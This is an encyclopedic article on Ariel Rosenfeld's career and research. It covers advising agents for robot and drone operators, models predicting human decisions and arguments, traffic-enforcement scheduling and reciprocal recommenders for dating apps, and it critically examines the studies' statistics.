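# Ariel Rosenfeld: career and research on human-agent interaction

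## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Ariel Rosenfeld is a computer scientist and professor in the Department of Information Science and Applied Artificial Intelligence at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan, Israel. He studies software that advises people, argues with them or tries to predict what they will do. His doctoral thesis on programs that advise people won an international prize for 2017. Much of his later work is about scientific publishing, including who writes with whom, how journals behave, and how to detect text written by a language model.

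In Rosenfeld's field, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions or messages to pursue a goal. Human-agent interaction is the study of how people and such programs work together, negotiate, advise or compete. One agent that Rosenfeld worked on as a student was designed to get drivers to save energy on their car's climate control. In 2018 he spoke about human-agent interaction at AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents. His abstract, in AAMAS's *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award*, describes a range of interactions from catching reckless drivers, where the agent's goal conflicts with people's, to robotic search and rescue, where they share a goal. He also argued there that building agents that deal with people requires psychology and economics as much as machine learning and optimization.

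An advising agent suggests actions to a person, who is free to ignore them. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), which Rosenfeld co-wrote, formally defines such an agent for an operator who supervises a team of drones and makes the final decisions. At each moment, the operator has a set of possible actions, including doing nothing. The agent suggests one of them by following an advising policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the mission. The operator can weigh the suggestion against alternatives before deciding.

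Barr and colleagues contrast this with the other common way of helping an operator, improving the interface. Clearer displays, or control by speech and gesture, make it easier to see what is going on and to give commands, but the operator must still decide what to do next. Full automation goes too far, since nobody is left to overrule it. An advising agent can find the right action and still fail, because the person may not take it or may take too long. So the designer needs to model the person as well as the task. The drone agent, for instance, relies on estimates of how long an operator needs for each kind of action.

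### Education and posts

Rosenfeld graduated magna cum laude from Tel Aviv University in 2013 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics, according to Bar-Ilan University. He started a doctorate in computer science at Bar-Ilan that October, and the university gives 30 June 2017 as the date of the degree.

His supervisor was Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan who studies autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, in which programs act on their own and must take account of other programs or people with their own goals. In 2007 she won the Autonomous Agents Research Award, an annual prize for researchers whose current work is an important influence on the field, according to IFAAMAS's *Awards*. Much of her work with Rosenfeld is about how agents deal with people. According to dblp's *BibTeX records*, a publication list from an online index of computer science, he wrote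 as a student about advice for people who run robot teams, advice for drivers, and arguments that an agent could offer people in a discussion.

Rosenfeld's thesis, *Automated Agents for Advice Provision*, won the Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award for 2017, which he received at the AAMAS meeting in Stockholm in July 2018. The International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) has given the award for dissertations from 2006 onwards. Supervisors nominate theses defended during the award year, with three supporting references. The judges look for originality, depth, impact and written quality, and expect good publications to support the case. Amos Azaria, one of Rosenfeld's co-authors, won the award for 2015.

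By then he was a Koshland Postdoctoral Fellow in the Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics at the Weizmann Institute of Science. He held the fellowship from 2017 to 2018, and Bar-Ilan University names David Harel as his supervisor there. Rosenfeld later co-wrote a short paper with Harel, a computer scientist, on combining executable specifications with machine learning. According to the biography that AAMAS published for the prize talk, Rosenfeld had lectured for more than ten years and had recently received a "Best Lecturer" award from Bar-Ilan, so the award dates from 2018 or a little earlier.

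He then returned to Bar-Ilan as a faculty member. By March 2019 he was listing the university as his affiliation in *Big Data Analytics and AI in Mental Healthcare* (Rosenfeld, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the uses of machine learning in psychiatry. His first department seems to have been Management, since Bar-Ilan University's *Dr. Ariel Rosenfeld*, an undated profile whose selected publications all date from around 2018, links to his page in that department.

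The date of his move to Information Science is less certain. *Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aviv-Reuven and Rosenfeld, 2020), in its version of 9 February 2021, lists both authors in the Department of Information Sciences, so he had probably moved by then. A shared address is not the best evidence, though, because the 2025 drone paper by Barr and colleagues lists all five authors in Computer Science, only weeks after Bar-Ilan University's *Prof. Ariel Rosenfeld* had placed him in Information Science and Applied Artificial Intelligence, the department's present name.

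He has the title "Prof." in that profile, from January 2025, and in the university's entry of March 2026, which also lists him as an adviser to master's students. Israeli universities use the title for both associate and full professors, so his exact rank is unclear from the title alone.

Bar-Ilan University describes the department as the only iSchool in Israel, meaning the country's only member of an international network of 130 information schools. Its research ranges from building language models to the ethics and social effects of AI, which suits Rosenfeld's mix of interests. In his early profile, he listed autonomous agents, human-agent interaction and human factors among those interests. By 2026 he had removed human factors from the list and added scientometrics, the quantitative study of science and its publications.

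### A reprimand, and a study of doctoral advisors

Soon after he started the tenure-track post, Rosenfeld published a few more papers with Kraus, mostly leftovers from his doctorate or direct extensions of it. His department chair reprimanded him and warned that this could harm his career. Rosenfeld was surprised and found nothing in the literature to support the warning. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) open *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* with this story, then look for the missing evidence.

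They combined a database of computer science papers with a crowdsourced family tree of academic supervision and a citation database, which gave them 3,401 computer scientists with at least five active publishing years after the doctorate. For each person, they calculated the share of each year's papers co-authored with the former advisor, then used a clustering algorithm to group the resulting curves. About 57% of the researchers stopped working with their advisors almost at once, 34% tapered off over roughly five years, and just under 9% carried on.

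Those who stopped at once had the highest mean h-index five years after the doctorate, at 24, compared with 22 for those who tapered off and 20 for those who carried on. (A researcher with an h-index of 24 has 24 papers with at least 24 citations each.) The first group's lead over the other two is statistically significant, but the difference between those two is not. Researchers who carried on also had careers about 10% shorter.

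The chair had a point, but the study is weak evidence for dropping one's advisor. The groups already differed before graduation. People who later stopped collaborating at once had written 49% of their student papers with the advisor, compared with 69% for those who later carried on. Someone who was already independent may leave early and succeed for the same reason, and the study can't distinguish this from a benefit of leaving. The difference between stopping at once and tapering off is also small, at two h-index points.

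Rosenfeld's own collaboration with Kraus more or less tapered off. Excluding preprints, dblp lists seven publications by him for 2018, five of them with Kraus. She co-authored two of his six journal articles in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. They published together again on negotiation in 2024 and on the drone agent in 2025.

### Collaborators

Oleg Maksimov, the co-author of the advisor study, published with Rosenfeld between 2015 and 2025. They first worked with Kraus and Noa Agmon on an agent that supports one person in charge of a team of robots, which they described in papers in 2015 and 2017. Maksimov then joined Rosenfeld and Kraus in a series on traffic enforcement, about where the police should send their cars, and later their drones, to deter dangerous driving. The series ended in 2020 with an article on a system in use. He also co-wrote the 2025 drone paper.

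Amos Azaria worked on the first robot paper, but his main work with Rosenfeld was on climate-control advice for drivers, also in 2015. Matthew Taylor studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. This learning is slow, and in 2017 and 2018 Taylor, Rosenfeld and Kraus studied how much people could speed it up by sharing their knowledge with the program, such as which situations are similar.

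Rosenfeld worked with Akiva Kleinerman on reciprocal recommendation, where both people must accept a match. A dating site, for example, has to predict two decisions for every suggestion. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus studied how to balance the two predictions and how to explain the resulting recommendations to users. Their joint papers on this date from 2018 to 2021. Kleinerman is also a co-author of the mental health papers that Rosenfeld has written since 2019 with David Benrimoh, of McGill University and the company Aifred Health. The largest of these, a 2023 preprint, pools six studies of depression treatment.

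Rosenfeld's most frequent collaborator in recent years is Teddy Lazebnik. dblp lists seven papers they wrote together between 2022 and early 2024, some with other co-authors. The papers cover subjects as varied as ventilation against airborne disease, a fungus that attacks coffee trees, co-author lists on Google Scholar, and detecting text written by language models. In 2025, a journal published their study of how individual scholars' writing styles change.

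Rosenfeld has written few papers alone. The exceptions include a 2021 article on predicting strategic decisions from emotional signals and a 2023 article on the quality of dblp as a database of journals. He therefore shares most of the opinions in his publications with co-authors, and when Kraus or Lazebnik is one of them, it is rarely possible to tell who had an idea first.

### Avi Rosenfeld

A citation to "A. Rosenfeld" in this literature may refer to Avi Rosenfeld of the Jerusalem College of Technology, who also works on systems that combine people and agents and also publishes with Kraus. His papers include those on NegoChat, an agent that negotiates with people by chat. He also wrote a survey with Ariella Richardson, whose first name can easily lead readers to credit it to Ariel. The survey, *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), defines explainability as the ability of the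 human user to understand the agent's logic. It applies the idea to a broad class of systems, from recommenders and tutoring programs to service robots and self-driving cars.

In their survey, Avi Rosenfeld and Richardson cite Ariel's work when they discuss how a system might persuade a person to choose an action. Avi's own papers appear a few entries later in the bibliography, under the same surname and initial.

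Readers cannot tell from a paper's topic, or from Kraus's name on it, whether Ariel or Avi Rosenfeld co-wrote it. Ariel has written with Kraus on negotiation and on explaining recommendations, which are close to the topics of NegoChat and the survey. The reliable check is the affiliation on the first page. Ariel's is Bar-Ilan, or possibly the Weizmann Institute for work from around 2018, and Avi's is the Jerusalem College of Technology.

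## Agents that advise operators of robots and drones, 2015 to 2025

Outside the laboratory, robots fail often. The robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001 each got stuck an average of 2.1 times a minute, and a person had to help them. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues cite this figure in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (2015) to explain why a single operator is soon overwhelmed. Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can run fan-out, and they estimate it by dividing the time a robot works usefully after an intervention by the time the intervention takes. For example, a robot that runs for 29 seconds between failures and takes ten seconds to free has a fan-out of about three.

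Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) published an expanded version under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They cite an experiment in which people supervising six robots did no better than people supervising three, and some did significantly worse. In another, performance dropped when the team grew from eight robots to twelve. US civil rules also limit each operator to one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations.

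Rosenfeld and his co-authors tried to improve how operators spend their time without changing the robots. Their agent compares the operator's current options and recommends the most valuable one, on the screen and by a recorded voice in a headset. In *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration using Advising Agents* (2016), Rosenfeld describes the agent as a "smart filter" between the robots' requests and the operator. The method formed part of his doctoral thesis.

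### The advice problem

The 2017 article describes the operator's work as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The states record where the robots are, what condition they are in and how the task is going. The actions are those open to the operator. The model has four other parts:

- C(s, a) is the time that the operator needs for action a in state s. Doing nothing costs zero, and an impossible action costs infinity.
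- P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The model also includes the state of affairs during the action. For instance, robots must keep away from an area while a worker is clearing it.
- R(s) is the expected reward in state s, such as the number of orders packed per minute.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

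An ideal agent would follow the optimal policy, the rule that picks the action with the highest expected total reward in every state and at every moment. Nobody can compute that rule for a realistic team. Ten robots that can each be on any of 100 floor squares have 100^10 joint positions, or a hundred billion billion, before counting orders, batteries and obstacles. Even dividing the tasks among the robots is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

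Rosenfeld and his co-authors therefore use k-step lookahead, which chooses advice by its expected value over the next k pieces of advice, not over the whole task. The value of advising action a in state s at time t is:

Value(a, s, t, k) = expected [reward earned while the operator does a + max over a′ of Value(a′, s′, t + C(s, a), k − 1)]

Here s′ is the state that results from a, and a′ is the next piece of advice. When k reaches zero, the calculation treats the last state as permanent and adds up its reward, discounted by γ, over the time left. The agent recommends the action with the highest value and recalculates as the situation changes.

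An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. A warehouse has ten minutes left and is packing one order a minute. Two fallen boxes block the only route to some of the packing stations. Clearing one box doesn't change the packing rate, but clearing both raises it to two orders a minute. Freeing a stuck robot raises the rate by 0.2 orders a minute. Each job takes one minute, during which packing continues at the existing rate.

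| Advice | Orders expected, one-step lookahead | Orders expected, two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Free the robot | 1 + (9 × 1.2) = 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Clear a box | 1 + (9 × 1) = 10 | 1 + 1 + (8 × 2) = 18 |

A one-step agent advises freeing the robot, and a two-step agent advises clearing a box. With three boxes, the two-step agent would make the one-step agent's mistake. The figure of 18 also depends on the operator following the next piece of advice. An operator who clears one box and then stops will pack 10 orders, fewer than with the one-step advice.

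Looking further ahead takes much more computation. The agent in the warehouse experiments could choose from 520 pieces of advice, so there were about 270,000 possible sequences of two and 140 million of three. The researchers reduced the number by skipping actions that were impossible at the time. Even so, they had to spread the three-step calculation over many processor threads to finish it within a second, and four steps were not feasible.

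### Packing orders in a warehouse

The first agent, for search and rescue, looked only one step ahead. In *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration for Efficient Warehouse Operation* (2016), Rosenfeld, Maksimov and colleagues added a second step because warehouse tasks depend on each other. For example, a worker can't pack an order before unloading all of its products. The 2017 article adds a three-step agent and a new experiment to test it.

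In their simulated warehouse, ten robots carry shelves to packing stations. One person unloads the products, packs the orders, and deals with breakdowns and fallen goods. During a 12.5-minute session, 26 orders arrive.

To estimate the reward, the researchers ran the simulation for 150 hours without an operator and fitted a formula for the number of orders completed in the next minute. The formula starts from the number of open orders and reduces it exponentially for obstacles and closed-off squares. It then subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of inactive robots. For the operator's time, they used averages from 30 computer science students who worked with a crude agent that passed on jobs in the order they came up.

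Another 30 computer science students then took part in the first real test. They all practiced the task once without an agent and came back a week later. In the second session, the 15 who worked alone packed 22 orders on average, while the 15 who received one-step advice packed 24.

The researchers compared one-step with two-step advice using 30 more computer science students. Each student had one session with each agent, and the researchers varied which agent came first. They again discarded the first session. Students packed 25 orders with two-step advice and 23.8 with one-step advice. The maximum was 26, so a better agent had little room to show an improvement.

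To test the three-step agent, the researchers couldn't find enough computer science students, so they recruited 30 students from other fields. They also drew a new series of orders and malfunctions, because the two-step and three-step agents had given the same advice more than 90% of the time on the old one. Each student used both agents, and this time both sessions counted. The students packed an average of 21.2 orders with three-step advice and 18.4 with two-step advice.

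The difference is statistically significant in all three experiments, so looking further ahead helped. But the last pair of scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because both the people and the orders had changed.

### When operators follow advice

The acceptance rate here is the share of an agent's suggestions that the person carried out while the suggestion was still on the screen. The computer science students saw about 56 suggestions per session with either agent. They accepted 91.6% of the one-step agent's suggestions and 80.6% of the two-step agent's, although they packed more orders with the two-step agent.

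In preliminary tests, the two agents had given the same advice about 80% of the time. If the students accepted this shared advice equally often from both agents, the whole gap came from the other 20%, where they must have accepted the two-step agent's advice about 55 percentage points less often. This rough estimate suggests that the students often ignored advice that made sense only with the next step in mind, such as clearing one of the two boxes in the example.

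In 2016, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that people sometimes didn't understand the reason for the advice and so didn't follow it. Another possible explanation is that one-step advice is closer to what people do unprompted. A student who would have freed the robot anyway counts as accepting the advice to free it.

The students from other fields then accepted 98.6% of the two-step agent's advice and 98.4% of the three-step agent's. Rosenfeld and colleagues admit that this weakens their explanation. They suggest the rates may have been high because students without a technical background relied heavily on any advice, or because the new series of orders was harder and everyone needed more help. Since they changed the students and the orders together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

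It also can't show whether these students would have followed bad advice, because none of the three warehouse agents gave wrong advice on purpose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who accepts 98% of mostly good suggestions may be judging them well, or may be doing whatever the agent recommends.

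The training phase with the crude agent came closest to testing bad advice. Students followed all of the agent's advice and packed fewer than 8 orders on average. However, the researchers paid them half a shekel for each suggestion they followed and one shekel for each order, so they had a good reason to obey.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. With the most detailed interface, they were more compliant than with the simplest one but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

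Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also had trouble spotting the AI's errors. On a set of low-confidence questions, 77% adopted the AI's suggestion when it was correct, and 61% did so when it was wrong. The warehouse operators may have been no better at spotting errors, and their high acceptance rates don't show otherwise.

### Search and rescue

The search-and-rescue trials, which Rosenfeld and colleagues first reported in 2015, involved 44 people and teams of ten small wheeled robots. The robots searched for green objects that stood in for victims, fires or weapons. Each operator had to classify what the robots found and rescue any robots that were stuck or lost. Everyone did the task twice, a week apart, once with one-step advice and once without, in varying order.

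The searches took place on a simulated office floor, on the real office floor with real robots, and in a simulated yard from the computer game Counter-Strike. The simulated searches lasted 40 minutes and the real one 15. Each cell in the table gives the result without the agent first.

| | Simulated office | Real office | Simulated yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Objects found | 31.2 → 37.7 of 40 | 7 → 14.1 of 20 | 30.1 → 34.1 of 40 |
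| Area covered (m²) | 462 → 529 | 305 → 462 | 845 → 1,144 |
| Robots' idle time (seconds) | 1,860 → 1,540 | 3,244 → 2,720 | 1,455 → 1,053 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62 → 55 | 62 → 55 | 61 → 57 |

The improvements in objects found, area covered and idle time are statistically significant. Operators also rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The evidence that workload fell is weaker, with p-values below 0.1 in the two office settings and no significant difference in the yard. In the warehouse, workload scores had been slightly higher with the agents than without, though not significantly. Operators followed more than 95% of the advice, and none switched the agent off, although they could. Of the 44 operators, 40 found more objects with the agent.

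The agent helped most with real robots, where it doubled the number of objects found. Rosenfeld and colleagues think operators felt more pressure there, and some said they were afraid of damaging the robots. But the real robots were also much harder to keep moving. Without the agent, they were idle for 36% of the session, compared with 8% in the simulated office. These percentages treat the reported idle times as totals for the whole team, since one robot can't be idle for 3,244 seconds in a 15-minute session. Operators without advice also found only a third of the objects, so they had much more room to improve. Only 12 people took part in this setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

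In preliminary tests for search and rescue, looking one step ahead gave the same advice as looking two or three steps ahead in more than 95% of cases. Rosenfeld notes that the operator's jobs in this task are relatively independent, unlike those in the warehouse. According to the 2017 article, quick gains are also worth taking when breakdowns are frequent and finds are uncertain.

### Training with robots that never fail

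To value a piece of advice, the rescue agent had to estimate how soon the team would find its next object. Collecting the data with human operators would have been expensive, so the researchers used a simulation they call "utopic", in which robots never break down or wait for an operator's response. They ran 150 one-hour sessions in each simulated environment, with one to ten robots, and fitted a formula to the results.

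In the formula, the expected time to the next object falls when the robots are further apart. It also falls with the logarithm of the number of working robots, so each extra robot shortens the time by less than the one before. Going from one working robot to two saves about 0.69 units of time, while going from nine to ten saves about 0.11. An agent that uses this formula therefore gives repairs more weight when few working robots are left.

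In this simulation, a repaired robot works perfectly for the rest of the session. A real one may get stuck again half a minute later and need the operator again, so the formula can overestimate the benefit of a repair. It also leaves out the time the operator will need for the objects the robots find. The advice still helped in all three settings, including the real office, but the estimates should be less accurate for a team that needs constant attention than for one that fails occasionally.

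### Learning from a few drone operators

Barr and colleagues addressed this weakness in their 2025 paper on drones. They call the utopic assumption highly unrealistic in complex environments. Their agent learns from recordings of people doing the task. Because a few recordings are too little data to train a model, they use each one to generate many synthetic trajectories, which are simulated missions that resemble the recorded one but have some actions changed.

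The program might handle a different alert, for example, or change the search settings ten minutes into the mission. Each simulated action takes that operator's average time for the action. The simulated operator also makes mistakes about possible targets at the same rate as the real one. Meanwhile, the drones continue to fly, search and raise alerts in the simulator. These simulations produced about 1,000 synthetic trajectories.

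The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the long-term value of an action. Finding a target is rare, so most moments in a mission earn no reward and give the model little to learn from. They therefore considered adding other measures to the reward, such as the area scanned and how long alerts wait. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a mean error of 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 22.

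They also checked that the synthetic missions resembled the real recordings they were based on. They made six imitations of each of ten recordings and used a clustering algorithm to group similar missions. The algorithm put 58 of the 60 imitations in the same group as their original.

During a mission, the agent lists the possible actions, predicts the result of each and shows the operator the three with the highest expected reward, leaving out any whose expected reward is negative. At first, the researchers put the advice in a separate tab, but operators felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts and often missed the advice. The researchers then moved it into the same list as the alerts, in a different color. Operators could still choose an action outside the top three, and sometimes had information that the agent lacked, such as a written message about where the missing people might be.

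In the experiment, each participant supervised six simulated drones searching a town in four 20-minute missions, two with the agent and two without. Half of the participants started with the agent. With the agent, participants found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and scanned 26.2% more of the area (p = 0.002). They also adjusted the search settings 6.75 times per mission, compared with 2.25 without the agent, and 4.25 of those changes came from its advice.

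The result for targets is less secure than it looks because Barr and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for improvement but not harm. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for area scanned would still be well below that threshold. Only the second batch of the study's 40 participants used the agent. That batch probably had about 20 people, judging from the ten unaided recordings of one mission. All the flights were simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of real wind, radio failures or the fear of crashing an expensive drone.

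The workload result is weaker still. The average NASA-TLX score was 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Barr and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that the agent doesn't substantially change the mental demands on operators. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. To support a claim of no added load, they would have had to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, and then show that the data rule it out.

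They also compared the new agent only with no agent. A direct test against an agent trained on perfect drones would show whether the human recordings justified the extra effort. The 20% gain in targets is about the same as the 21% gain in objects found with the older agent in the simulated office. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign yet that the more realistic training gives better advice.

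Newer systems leave fewer of these decisions to the operator. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator launches a whole drone mission with one instruction in plain language. The drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. The developers still plan to test the system with human operators, including how well the operators catch its errors.

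## Predicting and influencing human decisions, 2015 to 2024

The robot agents chose their advice as if the operator would follow it. In other work from the same years, Rosenfeld tried to predict what people would actually decide. People misjudge odds, care about fairness and choose differently in different contexts, so an agent that assumes they act rationally will often mispredict their decisions.

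Rosenfeld and Kraus's book *Predicting Human Decision-Making* (January 2018) ranges from security, where the agent and the person are opponents, to personal robotic assistants, where they cooperate. Rosenfeld taught the same subject that year in Bolzano, Italy. His slides, also titled *Predicting Human Decision-Making*, divide the methods into expert-driven ones, which start from a theory of how people choose, and data-driven ones, which learn from past choices.

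### Predictions from theory and from data

In the simplest expert-driven model, people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Game theory extends this to several people who must each consider what the others will do. Rosenfeld thinks such models predict real behavior only in some cases, such as when the game is simple, the players have had practice and the stakes are high enough to override social norms.

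Quantal response is a more forgiving model. It assumes that people usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones:

Probability of option j = exp(λU_j) / sum of exp(λU_i) over all options i

Here U is the utility of an option and λ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. One of Rosenfeld's slides has three options worth 1.5, 2.5 and 5. With λ = 0, the person chooses at random. With λ = 0.76, the person chooses them with probabilities of about 6%, 12% and 82%, and with a very large λ the person always takes the best option.

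The difference matters when an agent plans against an opponent. In another of his examples, police can guard one of two airport terminals. The first number in each cell is the police's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Police at terminal 1 | 5, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Police at terminal 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

The police commit to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the police should guard terminal 1 just under 60% of the time. The attacker then slightly prefers terminal 1, and the police average about 1 point. But an attacker who follows quantal response with λ = 0.76 attacks both terminals about equally often, which cuts the police's average to 0.6 points. Against this attacker, the police would do slightly better by guarding terminal 1 about 64% of the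 time.

Data-driven models need records of many decisions, and Rosenfeld warns that such records are hard to get in many settings. A hybrid model uses theory to choose the learning program's inputs. Suppose someone can have 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 3.2, but its worst outcome is 0. A program that receives both facts can learn how much weight people give to the worst case.

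Rosenfeld tells his audience not to expect 90% accuracy and jokes that anyone who gets it is probably cheating. He thinks a mediocre model may be enough if the agent using it performs well.

### Suggesting the next argument

His work on arguments shows that a good prediction of what someone will say can be very different from a good suggestion. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) designed agents that follow a discussion between two people and suggest arguments to one of them. They first tested several ways of predicting what a person would say next, using questionnaires, old telephone conversations and online chats.

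One candidate was argumentation theory, which represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support each other and provides rules for which ones a logical person should accept. In one test question, a couple is discussing whether to buy an SUV, and one partner objects that it is too expensive. The participant replies for the other partner and can say that good loans are available, that interest rates will be high, that SUVs are safe or that taxes on them are high. Under the theory, the loan argument should be rejected because the point about interest rates defeats it, but 37% of participants chose it, more than chose any other reply.

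64 American online workers and 78 Israeli computer science students answered six such questions. In 67.3% of their answers, they picked an argument that the theory accepts, but most questions had several such arguments. Someone who used the theory to guess the exact answer would be right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess and 43% for always naming the most popular answer. In the real discussions, 22% of people used two conflicting arguments.

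Machine learning did much better. The model's inputs included how closely an argument was linked to the last one, how much support it had and which side the person seemed to be on. Given five of a person's answers, the model predicted the sixth correctly for 72% of the Americans and 78% of the Israelis. In telephone conversations about capital punishment, with 30 possible arguments, the model's top three predictions included the person's next argument 71% to 76% of the time.

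That accuracy depended on training with earlier conversations about the same topic. When Rosenfeld and Kraus trained a model on other topics, its top three predictions were right only 12% of the time, even though the training data included discussions by the same people. Simple rules that picked the most closely linked arguments averaged 57% without any training.

They then built nine agents and tested each in 17 online chats about flu vaccination. The 306 participants chatted in pairs, and one person in each pair had an agent that showed three suggestions after each argument. Users had to type out their arguments and couldn't just click on a suggestion. The table shows six of the agents.

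| The agent's three suggestions | Share of the user's arguments that came from them | Users reporting a benefit, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Two predicted, one closely linked | 62% | 17 |
| Closely linked to the last argument | 47% | 12 |
| Predicted by machine learning | 26% | 12 |
| Accepted by argumentation theory | 11% | 4 |
| Random | 10% | 3 |
| Distantly linked to the last argument | 3% | 1 |

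The mixed agent's lead in the middle column is statistically significant. Rosenfeld and Kraus think that predicted arguments please users by supporting their views but can seem trite. They think closely linked arguments are fresher but don't always fit what the user believes, so a mixture offers some of the benefits of each.

The 26% for predicted arguments is surprisingly low. If the model had been as accurate as in the earlier tests, even users who ignored the screen would have matched its suggestions more often. The model was trained on chats in which people chose arguments from a list, so it may have worked less well in free conversation. Or people may avoid saying something once they have seen a machine suggest it. The agent also left out arguments that had already come up, but a version that could repeat them did even worse, at 19%.

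### Police and reckless drivers

Traffic enforcement resembles the airport problem because drivers adjust to where they see the police. *Optimizing Traffic Enforcement* (Rosenfeld, Maksimov and Kraus, 2017) reports that many police forces choose locations by rules of thumb or send cars to accident hotspots. Rosenfeld's approach first predicts when and where the risk is high, then estimates how much a patrol would reduce it. A patrol can affect drivers' behavior beyond its own stretch of road and after it has left.

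The schedule is hard to compute because the value of sending one car somewhere depends on where the other cars are and where they have been. In *When Security Games Hit Traffic*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2017) presented an algorithm that accounts for both and still guarantees the best schedule under the model. In tests on artificial and real road networks, it was significantly faster than several alternatives.

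Rosenfeld, Maksimov and Kraus report in a 2020 article, also called *When Security Games Hit Traffic*, that the Israeli traffic police use a system based on this approach. *Optimal Cruiser-Drone Traffic Enforcement Under Energy Limitation* (2018) adds drones, which soon run out of power. Police cars patrol and also recharge or refuel the drones, and the planner works out where the cars and drones should meet.

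Neither the guarantee nor the speed shows that the roads became safer. The best schedule under the model is only as good as the model's assumptions about drivers. If drivers start speeding again sooner than the model predicts, the police will leave some roads unwatched for too long. Measuring the benefit would require comparing accidents or dangerous driving on roads with the new schedules and similar roads with the old ones.

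### Matches that both people must accept

On a dating site, a recommendation succeeds only if the user writes to the recommended person and that person replies positively. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Optimally Balancing Receiver and Recommended Users' Importance in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, predicted the two decisions separately and combined them:

Score = α × (user's interest) + (1 − α) × (chance of a positive reply)

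They estimated a user's interest in someone by measuring how much the user's message recipients overlapped with those of the other people who had written to that person. To estimate the chance of a reply, they trained a model on 35,000 first messages from Doovdevan, an Israeli dating app with about 32,000 users. Only about 7% of those messages had received a positive reply.

The program finds the weight α for each user by checking which value would have ranked the successful contacts highest among the profiles that the user has viewed. Someone who writes to almost anyone and rarely gets an answer needs a low α, so that the app recommends people who are likely to reply. A cautious user who usually gets answers needs a higher α. For most men, the chance of a reply predicted success better than their own interest did, and the reverse was true for most women.

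The researchers tested the method on 398 active users, who each received three recommendations. They compared it with an existing method that gives both sides equal weight.

| | Equal weights | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen in the inbox | 320 | 356 |
| Recommendations opened | 174 | 147 |
| Recommended people the user wrote to | 171 | 138 |
| Positive replies | 1 | 8 |

Users found the new recommendations less appealing but had a significantly higher average success rate per message with them. However, the whole comparison is based on nine positive replies. Users in the second group also wrote to far more people overall (1,945 compared with 889), most of whom had not been recommended to them. They may have been more active or more sociable from the start.

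The second study, *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments* (Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2018), compared one-sided explanations, which tell users why they might like someone, with reciprocal ones, which also tell them why that person might like them. Its three experiments had 287 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 59 people rated recommendations on a simulated dating site, where accepting one carried no penalty. They rated recommendations with one-sided explanations 3.76 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.34 for those with reciprocal explanations. They also trusted the system more when it gave one-sided explanations. In the second experiment, 67 new participants gained three to four points for a positive reply and lost three for a rejection, and their pay depended on their score. This time, people accepted more recommendations with reciprocal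 explanations, an average of 3.49 out of five, compared with 2.83 with one-sided ones.

The third experiment took place on Doovdevan, with 161 active users. Those who received reciprocal explanations wrote to 53% of the recommended people whose profiles they opened, compared with 36% for those who received one-sided explanations. Kleinerman and colleagues think the extra information makes people more confident and so more willing to risk rejection. When users risk nothing by writing, the information may be unnecessary or may conflict with how they see themselves.

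The increase was significant for women (24% to 38%) but not for men (55% to 64%). This doesn't establish that the explanations work better for women, since the increases were fairly close and the groups were small. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld, Ricci and Kraus later combined the explanations and the personal weights in *Supporting users in finding successful matches in reciprocal recommender systems* (2021).

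### Persuasion and manipulation

On the live app, privacy rules prevented the researchers from revealing what the recommended person liked. For the reciprocal explanation, they instead told users that they fitted the other person's preferences and that a positive reply was likely. The recommendations came from the equal-weights method. In the other Doovdevan experiment, that method led to one positive reply from 171 people contacted. If replies were nearly as rare this time, the explanation persuaded people to take a risk by giving them false hope. Kleinerman and colleagues counted messages and log-ins but not replies, so their results don't show whether users were better off.

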